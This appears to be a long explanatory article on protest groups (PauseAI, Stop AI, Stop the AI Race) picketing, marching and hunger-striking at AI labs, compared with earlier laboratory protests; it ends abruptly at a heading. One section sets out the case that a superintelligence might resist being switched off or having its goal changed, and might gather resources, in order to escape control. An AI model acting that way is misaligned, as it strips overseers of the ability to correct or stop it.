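# Protests and hunger strikes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

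## The three companies, the protest groups and the idea of a pause

Since May 2023, people who want to halt the development of more powerful AI have protested outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies make the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and they build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The chief executives of all three have signed a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The protests began as small groups with signs. By 2026, some were marches of several hundred people, and a few protesters had gone on hunger strike.

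One hunger strike started on 1 September 2025, when Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, brought a folding chair to an entrance of Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, describes a slight man alone under a ten-storey office block. A chalkboard next to the chair showed the day of the strike, Day 1, and a demand that Anthropic "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" On X, Reichstadter asked the company's managers, directors and employees to stop at once and to help repair the harm they had already done.

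Anthropic may seem an odd company to protest against, because it talks about the dangers of AI more than almost any other company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also started with people who thought the technology could go badly wrong.

### How the labs came to present themselves as careful

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest of the three companies, in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can. In a 2011 online interview, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

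Sam Altman wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit, reasoning that a lab with no shareholders to pay could put the public first. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-minded project that came close to building AGI before it did. To raise money, OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and made it a public benefit corporation in 2025, under the formal control of the original nonprofit.

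Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted safety at its centre. Their argument for building the technology they warn about is roughly that powerful AI is probably coming whatever they do, so cautious people had better be among those who make it, and that nobody can study the dangers of frontier models without having some. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules linking what its models can do to the safeguards it must have in place. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering ever, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

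The best-known warning from the labs is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. The statement commits nobody to anything in particular, gives no estimate of the risk and does not mention slowing down. None of the three men had signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, guesses that the labs would like to pause but feel competitive pressure to carry on.

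Some protesters doubt that the companies spoke up of their own accord. PauseAI, one of the groups that organise the protests, says in its *FAQ* that scientists and activists raised the alarm first and that the labs followed only when they had to. As evidence, it dates OpenAI's first mention of existential risk to 22 May 2023, but OpenAI had already written in February 2023 that it would operate as if the risks were existential. PauseAI still seems right that people with no AI to sell were warning of these risks long before the companies were.

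### Why superintelligence might escape control

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The worry about it starts with how engineers make AI models. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they understand only part of the result. So a model can end up pursuing something close to, but different from, what they wanted.

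In a weak system that is a bug, and somebody fixes it. A system that plans better than people do is harder to fix, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal, and if the system has more money and computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which gets rid of humans because they are in the way. The machine would not need to hate anyone or feel anything to do this. Reichstadter told Morgan that such systems could become powerful enough to control the world "even without consciousness".

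The problem gets worse once AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, because each improvement speeds up the next and people might have little time to notice a mistake. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement (RSI). Futurism reported that Michaël Trazzi, who organises marches in San Francisco, gave this to local reporters as the reason for wanting a pause. Anthropic also writes on its website, which KQED quotes, that RSI is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

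People hold this view with very different degrees of confidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued it for some two decades, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that the key question is what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans, and that a lab might cross the important lines without noticing. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a campaign page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives the bluntest version, that if anyone makes a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Stop AI, a protest group, argues that nobody should build such a system because no experiment could ever show that it will stay safe forever. No experiment can show that about a bridge or a vaccine either, so the argument depends on how bad and how permanent the failure would be.

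Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, says in a press release from PauseAI (2026) that most experts put the chance of extinction somewhere between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. Elsewhere, PauseAI gives lower figures for AI researchers in general, whose average estimate of a very bad outcome is about 14% and whose median is 5%. Among safety researchers the average is 30%, with answers from 2% to 97%. Half of the AI researchers asked said 5% or less, so Russell's "most experts" is hard to explain unless he means safety researchers. PauseAI also concedes that safety researchers probably chose the field because they were already worried. All these figures are opinions, and nobody knows how to measure the risk itself.

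### The groups and what they ask for

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). It is more a network of national groups than a single body. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, runs PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who was studying for a doctorate at Oxford in late 2025, directs PauseAI UK. The network is small compared with the industry it opposes. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, put its spending at under $600,000 over three years, across more than 15 countries.

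Its demand is in its name, but what would a pause actually stop? The fullest answer is in the proposal that PauseAI (2024) put out in October of that year. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
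- its training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

PauseAI's proposed treaty would bind every member of the United Nations to the ban. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. Inspectors could watch for secret training by tracking chips, checking energy use and visiting data centres. The ban would have no end date, and PauseAI wants it to stay if nobody can make such systems safe.

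Most existing AI would keep running, as the proposal does not cover narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI also has no objection to its members using chatbots. It lists "Using AI is ok" among its values and uses AI to translate its website. Research would continue as well. Elmore argues that it might even improve, because academics outside the companies, who now tend to publish on models a year or more out of date, would have a chance to catch up. However, many models have passed the threshold of 10^25 operations since 2024, including some that anyone can download, so a pause on these terms would now stop much more than work at the frontier.

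Under PauseAI's code of conduct, everyone who joins its protests must stay nonviolent, obey the law and cooperate with the police. Two early members, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, wanted to use civil disobedience, openly breaking a law without violence and accepting arrest. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." In 2024, Reichstadter and Kirchner founded Stop AI in San Francisco.

Stop AI proposes a permanent ban. It wants governments to end all work on general-purpose models and destroy every existing one that matches or outperforms GPT-4, including those that a pause would leave running. It would start with the same limit of 10^25 operations and then lower it to 10^12, which it likens to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This looks like a slip, because Watson's figure is a speed in operations per second, while a training limit counts total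 operations, and an ordinary laptop can perform 10^12 in seconds. Taken literally, the limit would cover a toy program that reads handwritten digits. Stop AI presumably did not mean that, since it says it wants to leave room for some specialised tools.

The group protests and blockades company entrances, and it promises never to turn violent. Neither founder is still a member. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, which would mean he was acting on his own when he sat down outside Anthropic. Stop AI has since said that it removed both men that year. It expelled Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted another leader, Matthew Hall, in November 2025. Under Hall, the group began to talk more about jobs, surveillance and weapons, as well as extinction.

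Stop the AI Race is the newest of the three groups, but it has no clear founding date. Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, protested outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters in September 2025, and the group's invitation to a march on 21 March 2026 treats that protest as the start of its campaign (Stop The AI Race, 2026). The group asks each lab's chief executive to promise to pause developing frontier models if every other major lab credibly does the same, with independent auditors to check. It describes its marches as nonviolent. It addresses chief executives, while PauseAI and Stop AI mostly address governments. However, at a march in London in February 2026, PauseAI also called on chief executives to back a pause as a first step towards binding international rules.

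### Pickets, marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Toolkit* (2024) uses "non-violent direct action" for everything from collecting signatures to sit-ins, and "civil disobedience" for the actions within that range that deliberately break a domestic law. The protests at the labs cover most of that range, and they differ a lot in who bears the burden.

PauseAI has mostly held small pickets, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. A few people stand at an office door with signs for an hour or two. The company loses almost nothing, although its employees have to walk past the protesters.

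Marches take much more organising than hunger strikes but require little from each person who turns up. The plan for 21 March 2026 was to rally at Anthropic at noon, leave for OpenAI at one and for Musk's company xAI at two, and eat in Dolores Park at three. No company would have had the crowd outside for much more than an hour, and it was a Saturday. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined a later march in July, remembers a marching band and a "goofy and polite" mood (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). A company stands to lose some of its good name from an afternoon like that, if reporters come.

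In a blockade, protesters sit in front of the doors or chain them shut, and staff cannot use them until the police clear the entrance. The protesters can expect to be arrested, and may also face jail and a court order to stay away. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters, Reichstadter among them, for blocking OpenAI's doors in February 2025. Stop AI claims that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. This is hard to believe for offices, at least, since engineers can log in from home and the computers that train the models are somewhere else. One of the group's organisers claims less in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), writing that a sit-in can be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention, but that stopping the technology would take many other communities. One event can also combine several of these forms of protest. On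 19 November 2026, more than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic and police arrested about four, KQED reported.

A hunger strike blocks no one and need not break any law. The company can carry on as before, while nearly all of the harm falls on the striker and grows each day. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, had reached day ten of a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026. Any pressure on the company comes from the possibility that the striker will be badly hurt outside its offices, and that its staff or the public will hold it responsible.

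## Earlier protests at nuclear weapons and biomedical research laboratories

Protesters used all of these tactics against laboratories long before AI companies existed. In June 1982, police arrested more than 1,300 people in one day for blocking the gates of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, about 40 miles east of San Francisco, where scientists design nuclear weapons. Other people fasted against the arms race, sometimes for months. Biologists also faced opposition, over gene splicing in the 1970s and animal experiments in the 1990s and 2000s, and in those disputes the opponents sometimes got part of what they wanted.

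### The Livermore blockades

About 7,000 scientists worked at the Livermore laboratory in 1982. Livermore and its older rival, Los Alamos, had designed every nuclear weapon in the American arsenal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why arms protesters in US turn to civil disobedience*. The Livermore Action Group formed in Berkeley in October 1981 to oppose this work. It hoped for worldwide disarmament and a fairer distribution of wealth, and as a first step it wanted to halt the design, development and testing of all nuclear weapons, according to TriCollege Libraries' *Livermore Action Group Collected Records*.

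Members of the Livermore Action Group organised themselves into small affinity groups. The members of each group looked after one another during a protest, and each group sent delegates to a council that made the main decisions. According to Ets-Hokin's *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records* (2022), some groups shared feminist or religious ideas, while others were made up of neighbours, parents or friends.

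The first blockades were small. One participant recalls in *Livermore, thirty years on* (Waging Nonviolence, 2012) that a handful of people blocked the south gate on 1 March 1982, and most of them got a week in the county jail. The blockade of 21 June was the fifth that year and by far the largest. *Blockading the Bombmakers* (Stallone, 1982) describes people taking to the road in waves, so that when police cleared one line, another formed further along. Supporters known as minglers filled out the lines and stepped off the road when officers came near.

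By half past one, police had arrested 1,332 of about 4,000 protesters. Those arrested included Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear weapons adviser who had leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Police arrested another 89 people the next day. Ets-Hokin gives slightly fewer arrests, 1,360, but counts 7,000 demonstrators over the two days.

Jack Kahn, an associate director of the lab, estimated that security for the first day cost between $500,000 and $1 million. Stallone points out that the lab spent about that much on weapons development every working day. The county reduced the charges against the protesters to jaywalking, which saved it the cost of jury trials, and all of them were free by midnight on Wednesday.

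The next summer the county was tougher. On 20 June 1983 about 1,000 officers met the blockaders and arrested 980 adults and 72 juveniles, according to It's About Times (1983), an anti-nuclear newspaper. The deputy district attorney, who had seen more than a dozen blockades in 18 months, asked for two years' probation on top of a fine or a short jail term. Anyone who blocked the road again while on probation could be jailed for up to six months, so most of the prisoners refused to go to their court hearings. They stayed in the circus tents where the county was holding them, and the tents alone cost $20,000 a day to rent. After about a week and a half the prosecutor dropped the demand for probation, and the judges settled for eight days in jail or a $240 fine.

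This was the campaign's clearest victory, though it did not concern nuclear weapons. The prisoners made one small demand of officials who could grant it and who lost money every day they refused. The campaign also gained at least one recruit in jail. Waging Nonviolence describes a young man who said in court that he had joined the blockade for a lark, and that two weeks of workshops with Ellsberg and the others had made him an anti-nuclear activist.

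Even so, the group had stopped growing. *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983*, by Haber (1983), one of the group's organisers, reports that a fifth fewer people took part in the second June blockade than in the first. Haber blamed the reliance on civil disobedience, which kept out people with jobs and families and left 30 or 40 organisers doing much of the work for a network of more than 2,000. That September the group agreed to add legal demonstrations and community organising. It held no blockade at Livermore in 1984, fearing a weaker repeat of the earlier ones, and dissolved in 1985.

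Kahn told The Christian Science Monitor that "the goals of the lab employees and the protesters are similar", but that peace talks needed a position of strength. MIT News reports that Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had feared dying in a nuclear war, debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and was so impressed that he moved to the town in 1987 to study the weapons designers. Many of them were Christians who were sure that their work was moral, and some were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, according to the University of California Press summary of Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites*. They knew nuclear war would be terrible and thought their weapons helped to prevent it.

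Roy Woodruff, the lab's best-known dissenter, had a different complaint from the protesters. He directed the lab's weapons programmes and resigned in October 1985 because his superiors had stopped him from correcting exaggerated claims about an X-ray laser for missile defence (Hardman, 2016, *UC Berkeley*).

Protesters could also press the University of California, which ran the lab for the federal government. Governor Jerry Brown had urged the university's regents to give up the contract, but they approved a new one after the blockades, according to Synapse (2017), a student newspaper at the university.

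A decade after the arrests, one of the blockaders wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can the Scientists of War Turn to Peace?* that few of the prisoners' ideas for peaceful research had made it into the lab at the time. When the weapons labs did look for civilian projects in the early 1990s, it was because the Cold War had ended. Weapons still dominate, making up almost 85% of the energy department's 2025 budget request for Livermore, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Lawrence Livermore Lab*. Waging Nonviolence argues that the worldwide movement helped bring about the treaty banning nuclear tests, and calls Livermore's part in it modest. That may well be right, but the effect of the blockades would be very hard to separate from that of everything else that happened in those years.

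### Fasting against the arms race

Seven weeks after the 1983 blockade, on the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, people in several countries began a hunger strike called the Fast for Life. One of them, Charles Gray from Oregon, had a last meal with about 200 friends before joining his wife, Dorothy Granada, and two foreign fasters in Oakland. Gray told the Oregon Daily Emerald (1983) that there were times to "risk our lives for what we really believe is precious".

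*Hunger strikers on wrong path* (1983), a critical editorial in the Oregon Daily Emerald, reported that the fasters would take only water until there was a "meaningful breakthrough" in the arms race. This demand gave Washington and Moscow nothing definite to agree to, and the fasters would have had to decide for themselves when it had been met. They stopped in September, after about 40 days, and in November NATO began to install new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Gray had taken part in an earlier fast connected with Comiso, a Sicilian town where NATO was building a missile base. By Gray's account, that fast achieved its three goals within two or three weeks.

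Charles Hyder, a 56-year-old astrophysicist who had worked for NASA, had a more definite demand. On 23 September 1986 he stopped eating in the park opposite the White House. According to *The Hyder Story, 1986-1987*, a retrospective by his supporters, he said he would not start again until the president or Congress committed to banning every nuclear weapon in the world by 2000. The demand was enormous, and the Soviet Union and the other nuclear powers would have had to agree to it too.

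The Press' *Anti-N hunger strike* (1987) reported that Soviet television showed Hyder nearly every night, while Americans mostly ignored him. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev publicly urged him to stop. American scientists who wanted disarmament were uneasy about a colleague starving himself for it. Shulman's *Physicist's Fast for Peace Stirs His Colleagues* says that twenty-four of them, including the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow, fasted for one day to support Hyder's commitment, "if not his tactics".

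Hyder ended his fast after 218 days, saying he might get as much done by running for president. His weight had fallen from 315 pounds to 140, according to The Washington Post's *Activist Ends Fast, Enters Campaign* (1987). He said he had taken only salt and water, though later accounts mention fruit juice and vitamins. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to scrap a class of missiles, but there is no sign that Hyder influenced it.

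### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

People argued over recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms) more at city hall than in street protests. Biologists themselves had raised safety concerns. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, and the next year participants at a conference at Asilomar in California worked out precautions.

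In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, learned from a newspaper that Harvard was planning a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. He called a public hearing, where he asked the scientists whether they ever had accidents. The hearing opened with high school students singing "This Land is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. According to *From Controversy to Cure*, Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium but got three months.

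The council passed this "good faith" moratorium by five votes to four on 7 July. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, the levels that federal guidelines required for the more dangerous work. The council later extended it by three months. Meanwhile, a board of nine residents, including a nurse, a doctor and a former councillor, considered whether P3 research might harm public health in the city.

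The board recommended letting the research go ahead under extra conditions, and in February 1977 the council agreed. Even Vellucci voted in favour, making the decision unanimous, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. Each institution had to write a manual of its procedures. The rules also went beyond the federal ones by requiring safety training and giving laboratory technicians seats on the committees that oversaw the work, the National Library of Medicine notes.

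So residents won a say in the research, but its opponents failed to force it out of Cambridge. Cambridge Day gives the ordinance, the first of its kind in the United States, some credit for the city's later biotechnology boom. Clear rules may have attracted companies, but Harvard and MIT surely did too.

### Animal research in Britain

Barry Horne, an animal rights activist, was serving 18 years for arson when he began a hunger strike in a Yorkshire prison on 6 October 1998. He had already fasted twice in 1997. He ended the second fast after the government agreed to meet his representatives, but the meeting made little progress, according to *Barry Horne Calls Off Hunger Strike* (1997) in the activist newsletter Earth First! Action Update. He began the 1998 strike with six demands, including an end to all licences for animal experiments. By the 60th day he had dropped every demand except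 a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) on animal testing, according to The Irish Times' *Lone animal rights activist ready to die for ban on tests*.

The government could have granted Horne a commission without closing any laboratories. He also had a point about its record. The Independent's *Animal welfare is a good cause, but it needs no martyrs* (1998) said that Labour had broken the spirit of a promise it made before the election, although the party denied that any such pledge stood. Ministers would not negotiate, and The Independent reported that George Howarth of the Home Office said the government could not respond to blackmail and would consider a commission in its own time. Horne ended the fast after 68 days with no commission. He died in November 2001, two weeks into another hunger strike.

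"Blackmail" probably referred both to the fast and to militants' threat to kill ten researchers if Horne died. "Everyone is scared to death," the Oxford scientist Colin Blakemore said in Times Higher Education's *'We're all scared to death'* (1998). The threats left few of Britain's 14,000 or so licensed animal researchers willing to defend their work in public, but they also made it much harder for ministers to give Horne even a small concession.

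A year later, activists set out to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. A 1997 television documentary had shown its staff mistreating dogs. The campaigners pressured businesses that Huntingdon relied on, such as its customers, banks and insurers. Any of these could drop Huntingdon and lose little, and many did. Huntingdon lost its British bank loan in 2001 and survived on American money. The Bank of England had to give it an account, and the government insured it when commercial insurers would not. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the company's listing at the last moment.

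Much of this pressure was lawful, but intimidation left employees and suppliers living in fear, and it is unclear how many firms would have left without the intimidation. In 2005 Parliament made it illegal to interfere with contracts in order to harm animal research. In 2006 a New Jersey court convicted six campaigners over the intimidation, and in 2009 a British judge sent seven to prison for between four and eleven years. The campaign closed in 2014, when Huntingdon was still in business.

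Opponents of animal research had more success against laboratories that had not been built yet. In January 2004 the University of Cambridge dropped its plan for a centre for brain research on monkeys, citing rising costs, including security. That July the main contractor for a new animal laboratory at Oxford withdrew, and construction stopped for more than a year. But Oxford found another builder, obtained court orders that restricted the protests and opened the laboratory in 2008. Hundreds of people, including scientists, had marched in support of it in 2006, which hardly anyone would have dared to do in 1998.

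### How these cases compare with protests at AI labs

| Case | Demand | Who could grant it | Cost to the target | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, 1982–83 | Halt nuclear weapons work | The US government | Up to $1 million for security in a day | Hardly any joined |
| Fast for Life and Hyder | Reverse the arms race, or ban nuclear weapons by 2000 | The nuclear powers | Almost none | Some scientists backed Hyder for a day |
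| Recombinant DNA, 1976–77 | Halt the riskier experiments for two years | The city council | About six months' delay, then extra rules | Biologists argued on both sides |
| Horne, 1998 | A public inquiry | The UK government | Fear among researchers | None of note |
| Huntingdon, from 1999 | Close the company | Its owners, or the firms it relied on | Loans, insurance and a delayed listing | None of note |
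| Cambridge primate centre | Do not build it | The university | The whole project | None of note |
| Oxford laboratory | Stop building it | The university or its builders | More than a year's delay | Scientists marched in its support |

A narrow demand helped in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the council could vote on a pause of a few months for two classes of experiment, but it did not help Horne. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban is about as broad as anything the Livermore group wanted. PauseAI's proposal has specific thresholds, as the Cambridge rules did, but it needs governments all over the world to agree, as Hyder's demand did. Stop the AI Race asks for a promise that a chief executive could make quickly, although acting on it would depend on every rival.

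Livermore's managers could not have ended nuclear weapons work even if the protesters had won them over, because the government paid for the work and decided what it should be. The managers of an AI company have much more freedom to stop training a model. In that way they are more like the University of Cambridge, although the university did not have to worry about a competitor getting ahead if it did not build its primate centre. Location also matters, because a city could regulate a laboratory inside its borders and the Oxford protesters had a single building site to obstruct. For an AI company, the closest match would be a data centre under construction rather than an office.

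Public funding also protected Livermore from the effects of protests at its gates. AI companies depend on investors and customers, as Huntingdon did, so in principle they are vulnerable to the same kind of pressure. However, a bank could drop Huntingdon and lose little business, while the leading AI companies are among the most valuable clients a bank can have. The Huntingdon campaign also worked partly through fear, and the AI protest groups reject violence.

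The AI protests differ most from the nuclear ones in the views of insiders. Livermore's scientists feared a war and saw their weapons as protection against it, while many people at AI companies fear the technology they are building. The closest parallel is the controversy over recombinant DNA, in which biologists were the first to call for caution and the Harvard scientists George Wald and Ruth Hubbard publicly opposed their own university's plans. Most biologists became less worried after a few years of experiments without a disaster, but the most worried AI researchers think a safe record with today's models would prove little about whether a superintelligence would be safe.

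People can share the protesters' fear without joining them. According to Synapse, supporters of the University of California's weapons contract argued that the country needed the weapons and that a university was the best place for such distasteful work. Anthropic's founders reason in much the same way about AI, and an employee who accepts that argument can agree with the protesters about the danger and still work there.

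## The first pickets, 2023 and 2024

The first known protest at an AI lab was much smaller than the Livermore blockades. In May 2023, two men put up a banner outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London, next to a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies. The local newspaper report *Watch out! The robots are coming* (Foot, 2023) names them as Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK.

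### Six days in May 2023

PauseAI had hoped for up to 30 people. Its call to protest listed aims including "to call for a moratorium on AGI development", to raise public awareness and to "create and leverage social pressure on Google DeepMind and other AI companies". It also wanted to set a precedent for regular, perhaps weekly, protests. It planned to picket DeepMind on a Friday and the following Monday, and to recruit over the weekend outside a London conference for effective altruists, many of whom already worried about AI.

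The organisers suggested dozens of slogans for their signs, including "What if we can't pull the plug?" and "We killed off the Neanderthals; will AI kill us off?" Stewart was so unsure which would work that he decided not to print placards in bulk and asked people to bring their own. He planned to hand out copies of the March open letter instead.

Stewart and Miller told Foot that DeepMind was not their only target. Miller warned that recursive self-improvement might quickly make AI smarter than Einstein. The newspaper illustrated this with an AI-generated picture of a Terminator-style robot at an editor's desk, and linked the protest to BT's plan to shed 55,000 workers. Foot could not get a comment from DeepMind.

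A three-day picket at OpenAI's San Francisco office was due to start the day after the first picket at DeepMind. According to PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), the organisers chose OpenAI because it was building the most powerful models. They asked the company to support a pause and wanted governments to hold an international summit on AI safety. They also expressed "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and staff. Two of the three days fell on a weekend, so few employees can have seen the protesters.

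On the Tuesday, PauseAI went to Microsoft's Innovation Center in Brussels. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and PauseAI (2023) thought the company was well placed to support a pause. But the group's main demand was for governments, and the European Union in particular, to organise the summit. "We can't just ask nicely for companies to stop," PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, told Khatsenkova (2023) in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, because they were under too much competitive pressure. He also saw a real chance that someone would invent a superintelligent machine "in the next couple of months". He was wrong about the timing, but his fear helps explain why the group was protesting within weeks of its founding. By mid-June it had nearly 300 members.

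The last protest of the week was at University College London, where Sam Altman was speaking on 24 May. Kahn (2023) describes half a dozen young men with signs beside a queue that stretched most of a city block. One used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. According to The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, their signs included "don't build AGI" and "our future, our choice", and in their leaflet they told OpenAI to stop trying to build AGI.

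Stewart, who was also there, wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment", which roughly means learning how to stop a superintelligence from harming people. Altman came out afterwards and talked briefly to the protesters. Stewart told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, although he had organised the DeepMind protest under PauseAI's name days before. At this stage the groups were probably little more than names that the same few people used for different events.

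| Date | Place | Planned hours | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and 22 May | Google DeepMind, London | Friday noon to 2 pm, Monday 5 to 8 pm | 2, on one of the days |
| 20 to 22 May | OpenAI, San Francisco | From 1 pm on the Saturday | Unknown |
| 23 May | Microsoft, Brussels | 11:45 am to 1 pm | Unknown |
| 24 May | Altman's talk, University College London | Unknown | About 6 |

PauseAI has been inconsistent about which protest came first. It advertised the OpenAI picket as the first protest in history about AI safety, but its *About Us* page lists the Brussels protest as the group's first public action. The DeepMind protest came before both, according to the dates on PauseAI's own list of protests.

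### Why the organisers wanted lawful, calm protests

PauseAI asked everyone coming to the DeepMind protest to read its code of conduct first. The eight-point code forbids verbal and physical aggression. Protesters promise to respect the police and bystanders, to report anyone who breaks the rules and to avoid saying things that could damage the movement's reputation. They do not have to follow police instructions that conflict with their rights or safety. Under the heading "Action over doom", they also promise to talk about solutions.

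In the code, PauseAI gives a practical reason for nonviolence: "Violence is the quickest way to undermine our message." PauseAI also warns in its guide for organisers that "some people already think we're crazy," so protesters should take extra care not to confirm it. Elsewhere, it encourages members to mention that many of them have technical backgrounds.

Much of the guide is about publicity. Signs should have large letters and no swearing, because the media often will not publish swear words, and photographers should crop their pictures closely so that the crowd looks bigger. PauseAI tells organisers that even one person can have a big impact if reporters take an interest. It also tells them that protests never backfire unless they are violent, though the movement was too new for anyone to know this.

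The protests were also easier to join than those at Livermore had been, because they stayed within the law. The organisers promised that the DeepMind protest would be "non-arrestable", with everyone standing on the public pavement, so a student or an engineer could take part over lunch at little risk.

PauseAI US later made the rules stricter. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group checks the signs at its protests and turns away any that someone could read as suggesting violence, such as those showing blood. One volunteer's job is to keep protesters from blocking the pavement.

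### No known picket at Anthropic

PauseAI's early list has 15 entries between May 2023 and February 2024, including a few protests that were not officially its own. The list includes two protests at OpenAI's office, one at DeepMind's and none at Anthropic's. The earliest known protest outside Anthropic is Reichstadter's hunger strike of September 2025, which The San Francisco Standard (2025) covered about two weeks later. A small earlier picket could easily have gone unreported.

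PauseAI already saw Anthropic as part of the problem. When it explained the Brussels protest, it named Google and Anthropic as companies racing against Microsoft. It probably left Anthropic alone because OpenAI was ahead and much better known, and Anthropic's reputation for caution may have had little to do with it.

### From the labs to governments

PauseAI soon turned to governments. In June 2023 it protested at the United Nations building in New York and in Parliament Square in London. On 29 September, Holly Elmore led a protest at Meta's building in San Francisco. She objected to the company letting anyone download its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

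PauseAI (2023) announced protests in eight countries for 21 October and expected them to be the largest yet for a halt to AI development. The day before the protests, organisers listed only seven places in six countries in *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*, leaving out the Berlin and Jerusalem events that were in PauseAI's press release. The British government was about to host the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. PauseAI wanted policymakers to ban superintelligence through rules that would apply before a company started training a model. It asked the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth.

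It asked much less of the companies, which only had to "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle". A company that felt trapped in a race could at least say that it would rather not build the technology if it had a choice. Stop the AI Race later asked chief executives for a much firmer promise.

The protesters had little reason to expect the summit to produce a pause. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the event, had already said that pausing would be "premature", and PauseAI quoted him in its press release. PauseAI still protested at Bletchley Park on 1 November, the summit's opening day.

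In a comment on *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*, a participant in the October protest in San Francisco guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people had walked or driven past in two hours. The commenter did not know whether the protest "did anything" and thought most of the benefit would come if it grew into something much larger.

After a protest at OpenAI in February 2024, PauseAI organised another international day of protest on 13 May, just over a week before the next summit, in Seoul. The group again wanted to reach ministers, and an early version of its announcement (PauseAI, 2024) repeats the October demands almost word for word. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported protests in 13 countries, and DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported them in 14 cities.

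In London, about 20 people stood outside the government's science and technology department and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe". One sign compared the future of the human race to Russian roulette. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for freelance work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out, but that she came mainly because she feared what later models might do. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who had protested at Altman's talk the year before, gave a speech about how AI companies treat their workers and take other people's work.

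Twenty people was ten times as many as Foot had found outside DeepMind. But even if all 14 cities had matched London, which was probably one of the larger events, the worldwide total would have been under 300. In a year, PauseAI had spread to many countries but had very few people in each.

### How much a slogan can say

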